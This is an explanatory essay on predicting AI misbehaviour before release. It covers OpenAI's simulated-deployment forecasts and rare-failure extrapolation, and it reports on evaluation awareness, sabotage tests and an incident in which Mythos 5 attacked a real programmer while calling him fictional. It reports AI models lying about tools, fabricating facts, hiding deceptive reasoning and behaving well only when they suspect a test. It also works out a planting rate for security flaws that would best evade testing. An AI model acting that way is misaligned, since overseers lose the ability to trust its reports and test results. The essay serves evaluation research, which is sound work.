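A model with identical weights can still behave differently in a test and in use. It gives each possible next word a probability, and the software around it usually picks one at random, so the same question can get different answers. Companies also put their own instructions before the user's message, connect the model to tools such as a web browser, and may let it keep notes about a user between conversations. If any of these differ between the test and real use, the model's behaviour may differ too. The company may also train the model further after release.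 OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on a new family of models, gives scores for recent versions of older models, and these may not match the scores in earlier reports.

Running the copy many times can account for the randomness in its answers. Angell and colleagues gave five small language models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next word. When it answered each request 10,000 times with normal randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Llama had looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but Qwen looked safer after about 1,000 answers per request.

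Small differences in the situation are harder to deal with. The same researchers had another model reword each request in 25 ways without trying to trick anyone. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the worst rewording raised the estimated chance that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. So even an exact copy of a system can give a badly wrong forecast if you test it on questions that only resemble the ones people will ask.

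### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, tries to avoid this problem by testing new models on conversations that people had with the previous one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method, which has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the model now in use, and cut each one off after one of the user's messages.
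2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix the grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour and have another language model apply them. The share of replies that it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same instructions to the new model's real conversations and compare the results.

This is like keeping every letter your last business partner received and having a copy of the new partner answer them. In the earlier notation, the old conversations provide *w*(*s*), the mix of situations, which you had to guess for your partner, and the new model provides *p*(*s*), its chance of misbehaving in each.

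The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 were with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers removed identifying details and left out business accounts and conversations with attached files.

The study covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved harmful content, such as harassment or help with a crime. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task or inventing the result of a web search. All were rare, with rates in GPT-5.4's real conversations ranging from about 2 to 320 per 100,000 replies.

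The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 long after those models came out. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then improved the method and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the real results. The published GPT-5.4 forecasts are these later ones, which came too late for OpenAI to use in deciding whether to release the model.

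### Which misbehaviours became more common

A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know whether anything will get worse. OpenAI usually checks this with challenging prompts, which are real conversations it chose because earlier models had misbehaved in them. These prompts cover nine of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Across the three releases, the real rates of these nine kinds changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in seven (54%). Across all 20 kinds, the simulation was right for 84% of changes of that size.

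The comparison covers only thirteen cases, and three of the six that the challenging prompts got wrong were about extremist content. No model had ever failed on the extremism prompts, so they predicted no change. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the challenging prompts in seven. If smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16. The simulation still did better both times, but by a smaller margin than in the original thirteen cases.

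Simulated deployment also predicted how often models would misbehave. Across 60 forecasts, 20 for each release, the correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where predicting 10 when the truth is 20 is as large an error as predicting 100 when the truth is 200. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's own summary, gives the typical error as a factor of 1.5. If a model misbehaved in 10 of every 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7.

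A correlation of 0.91 is less impressive given that some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. Anyone who knew that GPT-5.2 often invented facts and rarely praised extremists could have guessed the same about GPT-5.4. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation's forecasts and about 0.87 for forecasts that reuse GPT-5.2's rates.

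### Assuming that nothing will change

Williams and colleagues made the same comparison in a formal test. Suppose the grader flags *K* of *N* real replies for some behaviour, and the forecast rate was *p*. The penalty for that forecast is

−[*K* × ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) × ln(1 − *p*)] / *N*

which is lowest when *p* equals the real rate, *K*/*N*. They averaged the penalty over all 20 behaviours, for the simulation and for a forecast that reused GPT-5.2's rates. The simulation's average was slightly worse. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the simulation would occur about 66% of the time, so the test provides no evidence that the simulation was better.

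Here are five of the behaviours, with rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools was very accurate, predicting a threefold rise that would have been hard to guess from GPT-5.2. The simulation did very badly on calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. It predicted that this behavior would nearly disappear, but the behavior became three times as common, so the forecast was 21 times too low.

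The overall result depends heavily on a few behaviours like these. Excluding fabricated facts would have put the simulation ahead, while excluding lying about tools instead would have put it well behind. The researchers also initially entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the simulation look better, and corrected the error after seeing the results.

The simulation was most useful for behaviours whose rates changed a lot. Its forecast was closer to the new rate than the old rate was for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but for only three of the nine that changed less. Before release, though, you don't know which behaviours will change that much. A forecast of a large change could be a real warning, like the one about tools, or a mistake, like the one about the calculator.

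Reusing old rates also can't reveal a kind of misbehaviour that the old model never showed. Calculator hacking was new in GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that their automated search would have caught it before that model's release, but this is only one behaviour, and a fairly common one. For GPT-5.4, they searched about 700,000 real conversations and found no new misbehaviour. They assumed the search would detect anything that appeared at least ten times. A behaviour with a rate of 0.003% would appear about 20 times on average, and fewer than ten times in only about 0.5% of such samples. So they could fairly confidently rule out new misbehaviour above that rate, if the search was as good as they assumed.

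### Why an exact copy behaved differently

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations that people had later had with GPT-5.4 itself. The model and the conversations were then the same as in real use. Any remaining gap had to come from the way they ran the model, such as its settings and tools, or from chance. You can write the full error as a product of two ratios:

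forecast / real rate = (forecast / rate on new conversations) × (rate on new conversations / real rate)

Here "rate on new conversations" is the rate in that extra simulation. The first ratio measures the effect of people having said different things to the old model. The second measures the effect of differences between the simulated setup and the real one. If one ratio is too high and the other is too low, they partly cancel out.

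With a perfect setup, the largest error for any behaviour would have been about 2.5-fold. The forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low, so the setup must account for at least an eightfold error. This means that an exact copy of GPT-5.4, given the same conversations as the original, showed this behaviour at most an eighth as often.

The researchers suspect the main cause was software that differed from ChatGPT's, and they have since changed it. The GPT-5.6 report gives a typical setup error of only 1.2-fold, though only for harmful content. For that report, OpenAI also simulated both the old and the new model and compared the results, so that errors common to both would cancel out. OpenAI predicted that sexual content that breaks its rules would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and that bad replies about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%.

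Improving a forecasting method can make its earlier forecasts harder to check. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) published forecasts for GPT-5.5 and called the method "still experimental". By the time OpenAI could compare those forecasts with real use, it had changed the method so much that it considered a fair comparison infeasible. A company that wants credit for its forecasts should keep the old version of the method running long enough to score them.

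The conversations also change over time. While a single model was in use, the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more from week to week than it did from one model to the next. Some of that may be because OpenAI changed the model's instructions during those weeks. The researchers think using only the most recent conversations would help, but past conversations can't show what people will ask once a model can do something new.

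### One reply at a time

The new model writes only one reply in each conversation, and the old model wrote all the earlier ones, so the simulation can miss misbehaviour that takes several steps. Suppose the new model tends to flatter a user for an hour and then give him reckless financial advice. With the old model's replies leading up to its own, it may never reach the point where it would give that advice. Putting your partner in ready-made situations has the same drawback.

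In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement. That may be because most of the misbehaviour they track can happen in one reply. Simulating more turns also means inventing what the user would say next, which brings back the problem of simulating people.

### Simulating the tools

When a model only writes text, its reply in a simulation does no harm. A coding agent also edits files, runs programs and sends requests over a network. If the developer connected an untested agent to real systems, it could do the damage that the test was meant to predict. But an agent tested without tools isn't doing the job it will do after release.

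OpenAI's solution is to have another language model simulate the tools. The researchers took about 120,000 tasks that employees had given to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When the new model ran a command, the simulator generated a plausible response. The simulator had access to the original session, the code as it was at the time, a database of past commands and responses, and, on a read-only basis, some network services. It could also run a command on the saved code if the command needed nothing from outside.

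In a test of how realistic the simulation was, GPT-5.4 had to pick the real session from pairs of one real and one simulated session. The tool simulator fooled it 11.6% of the time with no help and 49.5% of the time with all four kinds of help, about the rate expected from guessing. However, GPT-5.4 also simulated the tools, so the judge may have had the same blind spots as the simulator. A newer agent might notice something that GPT-5.4 missed.

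As a further check, the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 on its own past tasks, and the simulated rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones. For GPT-5.5, the simulation predicted slightly more misbehaviour than for GPT-5.4, nearly all of it minor. About 0.01% of replies from each model reached the second-highest level of severity, and none reached the highest. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that in a simulation on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

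OpenAI describes the GPT-5.5 results as a guide to how the agent will behave inside the company. Its employees probably give an agent different tasks and permissions than customers would.

### Whether the conversations look like tests

Using real conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested. A model with this recognition, called evaluation awareness, may behave better than it otherwise would. To measure how recognisable different conversations were, Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to classify whether each one came from a test. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of conversations in every group of traditional tests. Its reasoning suggested that it identified the traditional tests by obvious features, such as exam-style questions.

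The researchers also looked for metagaming, their term for any reasoning about oversight, such as what a grader might want. It appeared in 0.12% of GPT-5.2's real conversations and in 0.84% to 76% of its conversations in traditional tests. The rate in simulated deployments was within a factor of 2.6 of the real rate.

### Checking the forecasts from outside

Outsiders can't repeat the main study because only OpenAI has the private conversations it used, a problem OpenAI acknowledges in a post about letting outsiders use the method. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the study with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. WildChat's users had agreed to publish their chats in return for free access to older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024.

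Forecasts based on WildChat, a public set of ChatGPT conversations, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders could use them as a rough check on a company's claims, though they may work less well for models from companies other than OpenAI because the conversations came from ChatGPT users.

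Outsiders also usually can't see a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Graders need this reasoning to identify some kinds of dishonesty. For example, a false statement counts as a fabricated fact only if the reasoning shows that the model didn't believe it. Without the reasoning, the average forecast error for such behaviours rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, but the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

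The developer could lose this evidence too if its models stop reasoning in readable text. Tomek Korbak, a main contributor to the study, is "deeply worried" about a trend in that direction, according to Transformer, an AI publication. If the trend continues, a forecast and its later check could agree perfectly because the same lies went undetected in both.

### Behaviour too rare to appear in the test

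OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure anything that happens in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million simulated ones. But a model that answers a billion messages a day and fails in one of every ten million would fail 100 times a day.

The method that Jones and colleagues use to extrapolate from a small test can forecast such failures. They convert each test query's chance *p* of a bad answer into a score,

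*ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*)

which rises as *p* rises. Let *S*(*ψ*) be the share of queries with a score above *ψ*. The statistical theory of extreme values predicts that, for many kinds of data, the logarithm of this share follows a straight line among the highest scores:

ln *S*(*ψ*) ≈ *aψ* + *b*

They find *a* and *b* from the ten highest scores in the test. Among *n* queries, the worst one will typically be at the point where *S* is 1/*n*. Putting this into the equation gives its score as

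*ψ* = −(ln *n* + *b*) / *a*

and you can convert the score back into a probability with *p* = exp(−exp(−*ψ*)). In effect, each time the number of queries grows tenfold, −ln *p* shrinks by the same factor.

Suppose you test a model on 1,000 queries and find that the riskiest 1% each have at least a one in 100 million chance of a bad answer, and the riskiest 0.1% at least a one in 10,000 chance. If *p* is that minimum chance, −ln *p* halves between the two groups, so you extrapolate by halving it again each time the share of queries shrinks by another factor of ten.

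| Number of queries | Chance of a bad answer to the worst one | Score (*ψ*) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100,000,000 | −2.91 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | −2.22 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | −1.53 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | −0.83 | Forecast |

If the model answered each of the 1,000 test queries once, you would almost certainly see no bad responses. But the forecast is that 100,000 queries will include one that the model answers badly about one time in ten.

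Researchers tested these forecasts on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across a wider range of test sizes, some with only 100 queries, it was within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low in 34% of cases. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was too low in 72% of cases. A forecast that is off by up to a factor of ten can still be useful when the alternative is a test that shows no failures at all.

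The researchers also tested the method on behaviour that no one had requested. They wrote 100,000 sets of instructions that gave a model different jobs and personalities, such as an assistant in sales or medicine. The model answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was to gain power, avoid being shut down, or copy itself elsewhere. The researchers forecast the highest chance that any set of instructions would make it pick that option. The average error was 5 percentage points, but it was 14 points when no instructions in the test had pushed that chance above 50%, which is when a developer would most need a forecast. A model's choice in a quiz may also differ from what it does when it can actually copy itself, just as the digital twins' opinions differed from how they handled money.

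If users find a new way to trick the model after release, the straight line no longer applies. Jones and colleagues also forecast for at most 1,000 times as many queries as they tested, while going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would be a millionfold increase.

### Rare failures in long tasks

Other researchers have since worked on measuring the tiny probabilities that such forecasts depend on. Angell and colleagues estimate them with fewer runs by sampling from a deliberately less safe version of the model. They used their estimates for 30% of a set of reworded requests to accurately predict the worst of the other 70%. Forecasting real use is harder, since the requests they predicted were only a little over twice as numerous as the ones they measured.

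Sampling from an altered model can give an unreliable estimate if the altered model fails in different ways from the original. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that if the altered model rarely produces one of the original's likely failures, a single example of that failure can dominate the estimate. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) avoid using an altered model in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. They start many answers with the original model and regularly shift computation to the unfinished ones where the model's internal signals suggest a failure is coming.

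These estimates are hard to check because ordinary sampling can't confirm a probability of one in a billion. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes new ways to score them. It also reports that a common simplifying assumption about a model's internal activity tends to make rare events look more likely than they are.

Agents that work for hours on their own make the problem both more important and harder. With more than a billion people running agents, even a failure in one of every billion runs would happen often. But Angell and colleagues tested only single replies from models that don't reason before they answer. They explain how to extend their method to longer conversations by multiplying together a correction for each turn, but the product could quickly become very large. If the altered model were 10% less likely than the original to take each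 of 100 steps, the combined correction would be about 38,000, and one run could count for as much as thousands of others.

### What the comparison with digital twins shows

The 0.91 correlation for OpenAI's forecasts and the 0.11 correlation for the Stanford twins in economic games measure different things. OpenAI's figure is based on rates averaged over a very large number of conversations, and such rates are much easier to predict than the individual choices behind the Stanford figure.

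The psychology experiments are a fairer comparison, because there the twins also predicted averages. The effects they predicted were typically about five times too large, whereas OpenAI's forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5. One likely reason is that OpenAI ran the actual model whose behavior it was forecasting, while the twins were a language model imitating a person.

The twin studies also tested whether a simulation can tell people apart. The nearest equivalent for AI is predicting which of two models will misbehave more. OpenAI's simulation predicted this correctly for 84% of the larger changes, and for 74% of all changes in the nine kinds of harmful content. The interview twins would correctly place a person in the upper or lower half for returning money only about 54% of the time.

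Williams and colleagues did not test whether the simulation could predict which conversations would go wrong. That would be closer to predicting individual answers.

For the partnership, though, OpenAI's study is more relevant than the twin studies, because it forecast how often one particular model would misbehave across all its conversations, and you want to know how often one particular man will cheat across all the situations he will face. To do the same for your partner, you would need an exact copy of him, a large collection of situations like the ones ahead of him, and a way to check the forecast afterwards. A careful embezzler would try to prevent that check.

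Even then, you could get the wrong answer for the same reason OpenAI did with calculator hacking. If some overlooked detail of the simulated office made your partner's copy steal an eighth as often as he would, you would estimate his risk of fraud at 0.1% when it was really 0.8%.

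## Can tests be trusted if the AI system recognises them?

A model might notice that a test differs from real use and behave differently as a result, as your partner's copy would if it realised that the simulated brother had never heard the joke. How much this distorts a forecast depends on how often the model suspects it is being tested, both in tests and in real use, and on how much that suspicion changes its behaviour.

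Suppose a model misbehaves at rate *x* when it takes its situation for a test and at rate *y* when it doesn't. It suspects a test in a share *t* of tests and, wrongly, in a share *u* of real situations. If the suspicion itself causes the change in conduct, then

real rate − test rate = (*t* − *u*) × (*y* − *x*)

For example, a model might misbehave 2% of the time when it suspects a test and 10% of the time otherwise. If it suspects half of all tests and no real situations, it will misbehave in 6% of tests and 10% of real situations. The gap disappears if the model suspects a test equally often in real use, or if suspicion doesn't affect what it does. If the model misbehaves more when it suspects a test, the results will make it look worse than it is.

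### Measuring what a model has noticed

The simplest way to estimate *t* is to search the model's answers and reasoning for any mention of a test. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a review on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test in 10 to 15% of audits of its behaviour, compared with 1 to 3% for earlier models.

Researchers can also load a finished run back into the model and ask whether it was a test, or show it a real transcript beside a simulated one and ask which is which. This measures what the model can recognise, which may be more than it noticed during the run, and the question itself suggests the idea of a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated hacking exercise that was really a test of whether models would stay within their instructions. Anthropic's Mythos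 5 raised that possibility unprompted in 2% of runs. When asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it answered correctly 45% of the time.

A third method looks at the model's internal activity. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, gave six openly available models 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. Each layer of a language model turns the text into a long list of numbers. If *aᵢ*⁺ is the list for the real-user prompt in pair *i* and *aᵢ*⁻ is the list for the evaluator prompt, the average difference is

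*v* = (1/16) × Σ (*aᵢ*⁺ − *aᵢ*⁻)

You can think of *v* as an arrow pointing from "test" to "real". To score a new prompt, the researchers measured how far its list of numbers lay in that direction. At the best layer of every model, a real conversation had more than a 70% chance of scoring higher than a test question, compared with 50% for guessing. But when another language model read the answers, it found no sign of awareness of being tested in at least 93.9% of them.

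The two measures also disagreed about which prompts looked like tests. The correlation between them stayed below 0.19, and in four of the six models a random arrow did at least as well. Real conversations and test questions differ in subject and style, so the scores may partly reflect exam-like wording that doesn't lead the model to conclude it is being tested. However, when Heidari and colleagues pushed the models' internal activity towards "test", the models mentioned testing more often, which suggests the arrow is related to the idea of being tested.

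A model's silence about being tested doesn't show that it is unaware of the test. It can use a fact without writing it down, and testers can't always read its reasoning. Reflection, an AI company, gives the same warning in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Its model Beam mentioned tests about as often in most safety tests as in ordinary conversations. In a separate set of audits, Reflection discarded any run in which a grader thought Beam had recognised the test. If you did that with a simulated copy of your partner, you would discard the runs in which he mentioned the simulation but keep those in which he noticed it and said nothing.

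### What gives a test away

A test can look fake because of its surroundings, such as files that no real company would have, or because of the task itself. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these two causes. The study, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, examined whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants inside an AI company.

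The researchers started with Petri, an open-source program in which one language model simulates both the user and the computer system that the tested model works on. They changed Petri's instructions and tools to resemble those of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. Then they had a language model summarise each session in logs of their colleagues' work with Claude Code as a task, and ran those tasks in the simulation. This gave them the same tasks in real and simulated settings.

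Most of the Claude models did worse than guessing when asked to tell a real session from a simulated one. The best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. The rebuilding helped, since Sonnet 4.5 judged the new version less test-like than the original Petri in 74% of comparisons. But the real sessions came from people who test AI for a living, so these sessions may have looked more like tests than most people's would.

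The sabotage scenarios were easier to recognise as tests. Every Claude model tended to judge them more test-like than real work, often because the stakes were so high. Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test unprompted in 12.7% of cases, or 17.1% when it reasoned before answering. For Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the researchers couldn't read GPT-5's reasoning. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* also reports that suspicion depends more on how plausible the task is than on how realistic the scenario looks.

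Souly and colleagues point out that a suspicious task doesn't necessarily make the forecast wrong. If a company really gave a model that task, the model would presumably be suspicious then too, so *u* would rise along with *t* in the formula. This argument works for tasks that occur in real use, but companies probably don't yet give models many of the tasks that worry safety researchers most.

The researchers found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models. A grading program flagged a few cases, but every case that people reviewed was a false alarm. The researchers acknowledge that this is better evidence about models that would sabotage work carelessly than about a model that would wait until it was confident nobody was checking.

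### Does suspicion change conduct?

Most of the evidence suggests that models behave better when they suspect a test. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which language models control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous tasks where its reasoning mentioned a test and in 39% of the others. Two other models differed in the same direction. But blatantly dangerous requests might make a model more likely to suspect a test, and it might refuse them anyway. In one case, the model reasoned that the "correct" behaviour might be to refuse, and then carried out the instruction. The researchers concluded that awareness of being tested didn't systematically affect the outcome.

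The purpose a model attributes to a test also matters. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) gave 55 harmful requests to Qwen3-32B, 500 times each. They chose the requests that most often led the model to mention tests.

| What the model's reasoning mentioned | Share of runs | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 65.1% | 34.7% |
| A test of its abilities | 10.4% | 42.6% |
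| A test of its safety | 10.9% | 79.8% |
| A test of both | 7.2% | 54.1% |
| A test of something unspecified | 4.0% | 77.2% |

Overall, the model refused 44.7% of the time. If mentioning a test fully explained the differences in refusal rates, and the model never suspected a test in real use, it would refuse only 34.7% of the time there. However, some requests produced both more suspicion and more refusals. Giving each request equal weight reduces the gap in refusal rates between "no test" and "a test of its safety" from 45 percentage points to 35.

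To test for a causal effect, Zhuang and Aranguri took runs in which the model hadn't mentioned a test, replaced one sentence of its reasoning, and let it continue. The refusal rate was 21.9 percentage points higher when the new sentence said the user was testing the model's ability to refuse than when it said the user was testing its ability to follow complex instructions. The paper is inconsistent about whether each sentence raised or lowered refusals from a neutral baseline, so the difference between the two is more reliable than either separate effect.

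Removing a model's suspicion that it is being tested is harder than adding one. When the researchers cut a run off just before the model mentioned a test and let it continue from there, it still made a similar remark 66% of the time. The suspicion evidently came from the request and the model's earlier reasoning, which the cut left in place.

Developers can also alter a model's internal activity directly. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Marius Hobbhahn describes an experiment from Anthropic's report on Sonnet 4.5, in which Anthropic suppressed internal features linked to ideas such as fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests much less and misbehaved more, making it more like its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. This suggests that some of the newer model's apparent improvement came from recognising tests. But Zhuang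 and Aranguri cite work on another model in which unrelated changes to the internal activity had as much effect as changes aimed at awareness, so such experiments need to include unrelated changes for comparison.

Other researchers have found smaller effects. Jonnalagadda (2026), in a draft report, cites a study by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff in which adding or removing sentences about testing had a limited effect on openly available models. By contrast, Bharadwaj, on the Alignment Forum, describes work by the company Goodfire and the UK institute which found that references to tests appear more often in the output of newer open models, and that this makes the models look safer than they are. The size of *y* − *x* therefore seems to depend on the model and the behaviour, so a developer can't use a figure from somebody else's experiment.

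### When a model took real people for simulated ones

In July 2026, the UK institute discovered that models in its hacking exercises had acted against real people and organisations outside the exercises. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches its targets through software they rely on. It targeted a real programmer with no connection to the exercise, but described him in its reasoning as a fictional character in it.

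Järviniemi and colleagues then tried to reproduce the incident without internet access. During long tasks, a model regularly writes a summary of its work and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before a key step, corrected its misleading descriptions of real people, and let Mythos 5 continue while another language model simulated the outside world's responses. This resembles Hanson's idea of a court that consults a copy of someone from just before the event.

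Mythos 5 continued the attack. It still did so in every run when the researchers added up to 16 clarifications to the summary, such as that the programmer was a real person outside the exercise. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs.

They also asked Mythos 5 about the programmer directly. With about four clarifications, it answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But it still attacked in the simulation, a mismatch like the one between the digital twins' opinions and how they handled money.

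Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking that the programmer was invented. It pointed out that he used AI coding tools, as many programmers do. In 12% of its answers, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial, although the date was correct. All the clearly invalid reasons that the researchers found supported the conclusion that he was simulated, which let the model continue the attack. As the attack progressed, it gave that answer more often, even though the evidence it encountered mostly suggested that he was real. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had rewarded whatever conclusions helped the model finish its tasks.

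This is encouraging but limited evidence that the simulation matches reality. The simulation started from a point where the real model had already gone badly wrong, and it reproduced the decision to continue. It couldn't measure how often Mythos 5 would reach that point.

To get a broader estimate, the researchers wrote 100 other simulated exercises, each starting after several failed attempts at the assigned task. They ran eight models on these exercises with the models' safeguards against hacking switched off. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver an attack on an outsider, and how often it wrote in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated.

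| Model | Attempted an attack | Stated that results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% |

Mythos 5's conduct in July was therefore not a fluke. But nobody has a real-world rate to compare with the 60%. The researchers also designed the exercises after the incident, so they haven't shown that simulation would have predicted it.

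### How the same test can err in both directions

In more than half of their runs, most of the eight models considered whether the internet services they were using were simulated. All except GPT-6 Astra stated that the services were real more often than that they were simulated. If a model thinks no real people are affected, it may do things it otherwise wouldn't, just as your partner might empty the accounts out of curiosity if he realised the money was fake. In that case, *x* is larger than *y*, and the test overstates misconduct.

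Suppose, as an invented example, that GPT-6 Astra attacks 35% of the time when it thinks the results are fabricated and 8% of the time otherwise. If it held that belief in 89% of runs, it would attack in 32% of all runs, which matches the test result. Järviniemi and colleagues mention that OpenAI found reasoning about being in a simulation in 0.76% of real use inside the company. If Astra held its belief that rarely in real exercises, it would attack in about 8% of them, a quarter of the rate in the test.

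For Anthropic's newer models, the exercises may instead understate the risk. These models attacked much less than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that their conduct was being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement is real. Opus 5.5 attempted no attacks in 300 runs, which by the rule of three would put its true rate at no more than 1%, or 3% if the three repeats of each exercise count as one. Neither limit holds if it behaved well because it recognised the test. The table is therefore not a reliable ranking of how dangerous the models are in real use.

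The July incident is a strong reason not to discount misconduct just because a model says that its surroundings are simulated, because Mythos 5 said the same thing about a real person. If a model talks itself into that belief whenever it needs an excuse, *u* will be high in the situations that matter, and the test won't overstate the danger by much. The clarifications also changed Mythos 5's answers but not its actions, so the belief may have been more of an excuse than a cause. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misconduct in a test as important evidence even when the model has reasoned that it is in a simulation.

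### The case for assuming a strategic test-taker

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) argues that testers should design tests to work even if the model is trying to pass them, unless there is compelling evidence that it can't.

A system can behave differently in tests without having desires or feelings. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and temporarily cut pollution. In an experiment with simulated organisms, researchers tried to prevent fast replication by checking for it in certain periods. The organisms evolved to replicate slowly in those periods and fast the rest of the time. Training that rewards good test results could similarly produce a model that behaves well only in tests, without anyone intending it. Kovařík and colleagues also describe a case in which OpenAI penalised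 a model for deceptive reasoning, and the model learned to hide the signs but kept the behaviour.

They work through an example in which a company gives a coding assistant 1,000 tests and then, if it finds no deliberate security flaw, 10,000 real jobs. Before testing, there is a 50% chance that the assistant wants to plant flaws. What a clean record means depends on what such an assistant can do:

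- If it plants flaws in a random 1% of jobs, it passes with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. A clean record leaves less than a one in 20,000 chance that the assistant is bad.
- If it recognises every test, it always passes, and the chance stays at 50%.
- If it can't tell tests from real jobs but chooses its rate of planting flaws, *p*, to do the most damage, it maximises (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ × 10,000*p*. The best choice is *p* = 1/1,001. It then passes about 37% of the time and plants about ten flaws after release.

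By Bayes' rule, a clean record in the last case lowers the chance that the assistant is bad from 50% to about 27%. This is much weaker evidence than in the first calculation, but the test still catches most bad assistants and forces the rest to behave well in nearly every job.

A less favourable case lies between the last two. Suppose that 1% of real jobs contain something that could never appear in a test, as when your partner's brother finished the joke. The assistant can behave perfectly until it sees such proof that a job is real, so it passes any number of tests and then plants about 100 flaws. If instead the assistant can often recognise tests but can't be sure that a job is real, a job with no suspicious signs may be its best opportunity to misbehave. It will then sometimes misbehave in a test that looks real, and running more tests gives you a better chance of catching it.

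The main reply is that developers can make tests indistinguishable from real use. The near-chance results for ordinary coding tasks support this, and OpenAI's classifier labelled replayed conversations as tests about as often as real ones. Igor Ivanov says that his set of tests, LURE, is indistinguishable from real use. He adds that Petri's measures against recognition work well when judged by what models mention, but that questioning the models still reveals more recognition. Kovařík and colleagues regard the reply as speculation about how future methods will perform on future models. More capable models will help developers write realistic tests, but they will also be better at spotting fake ones.

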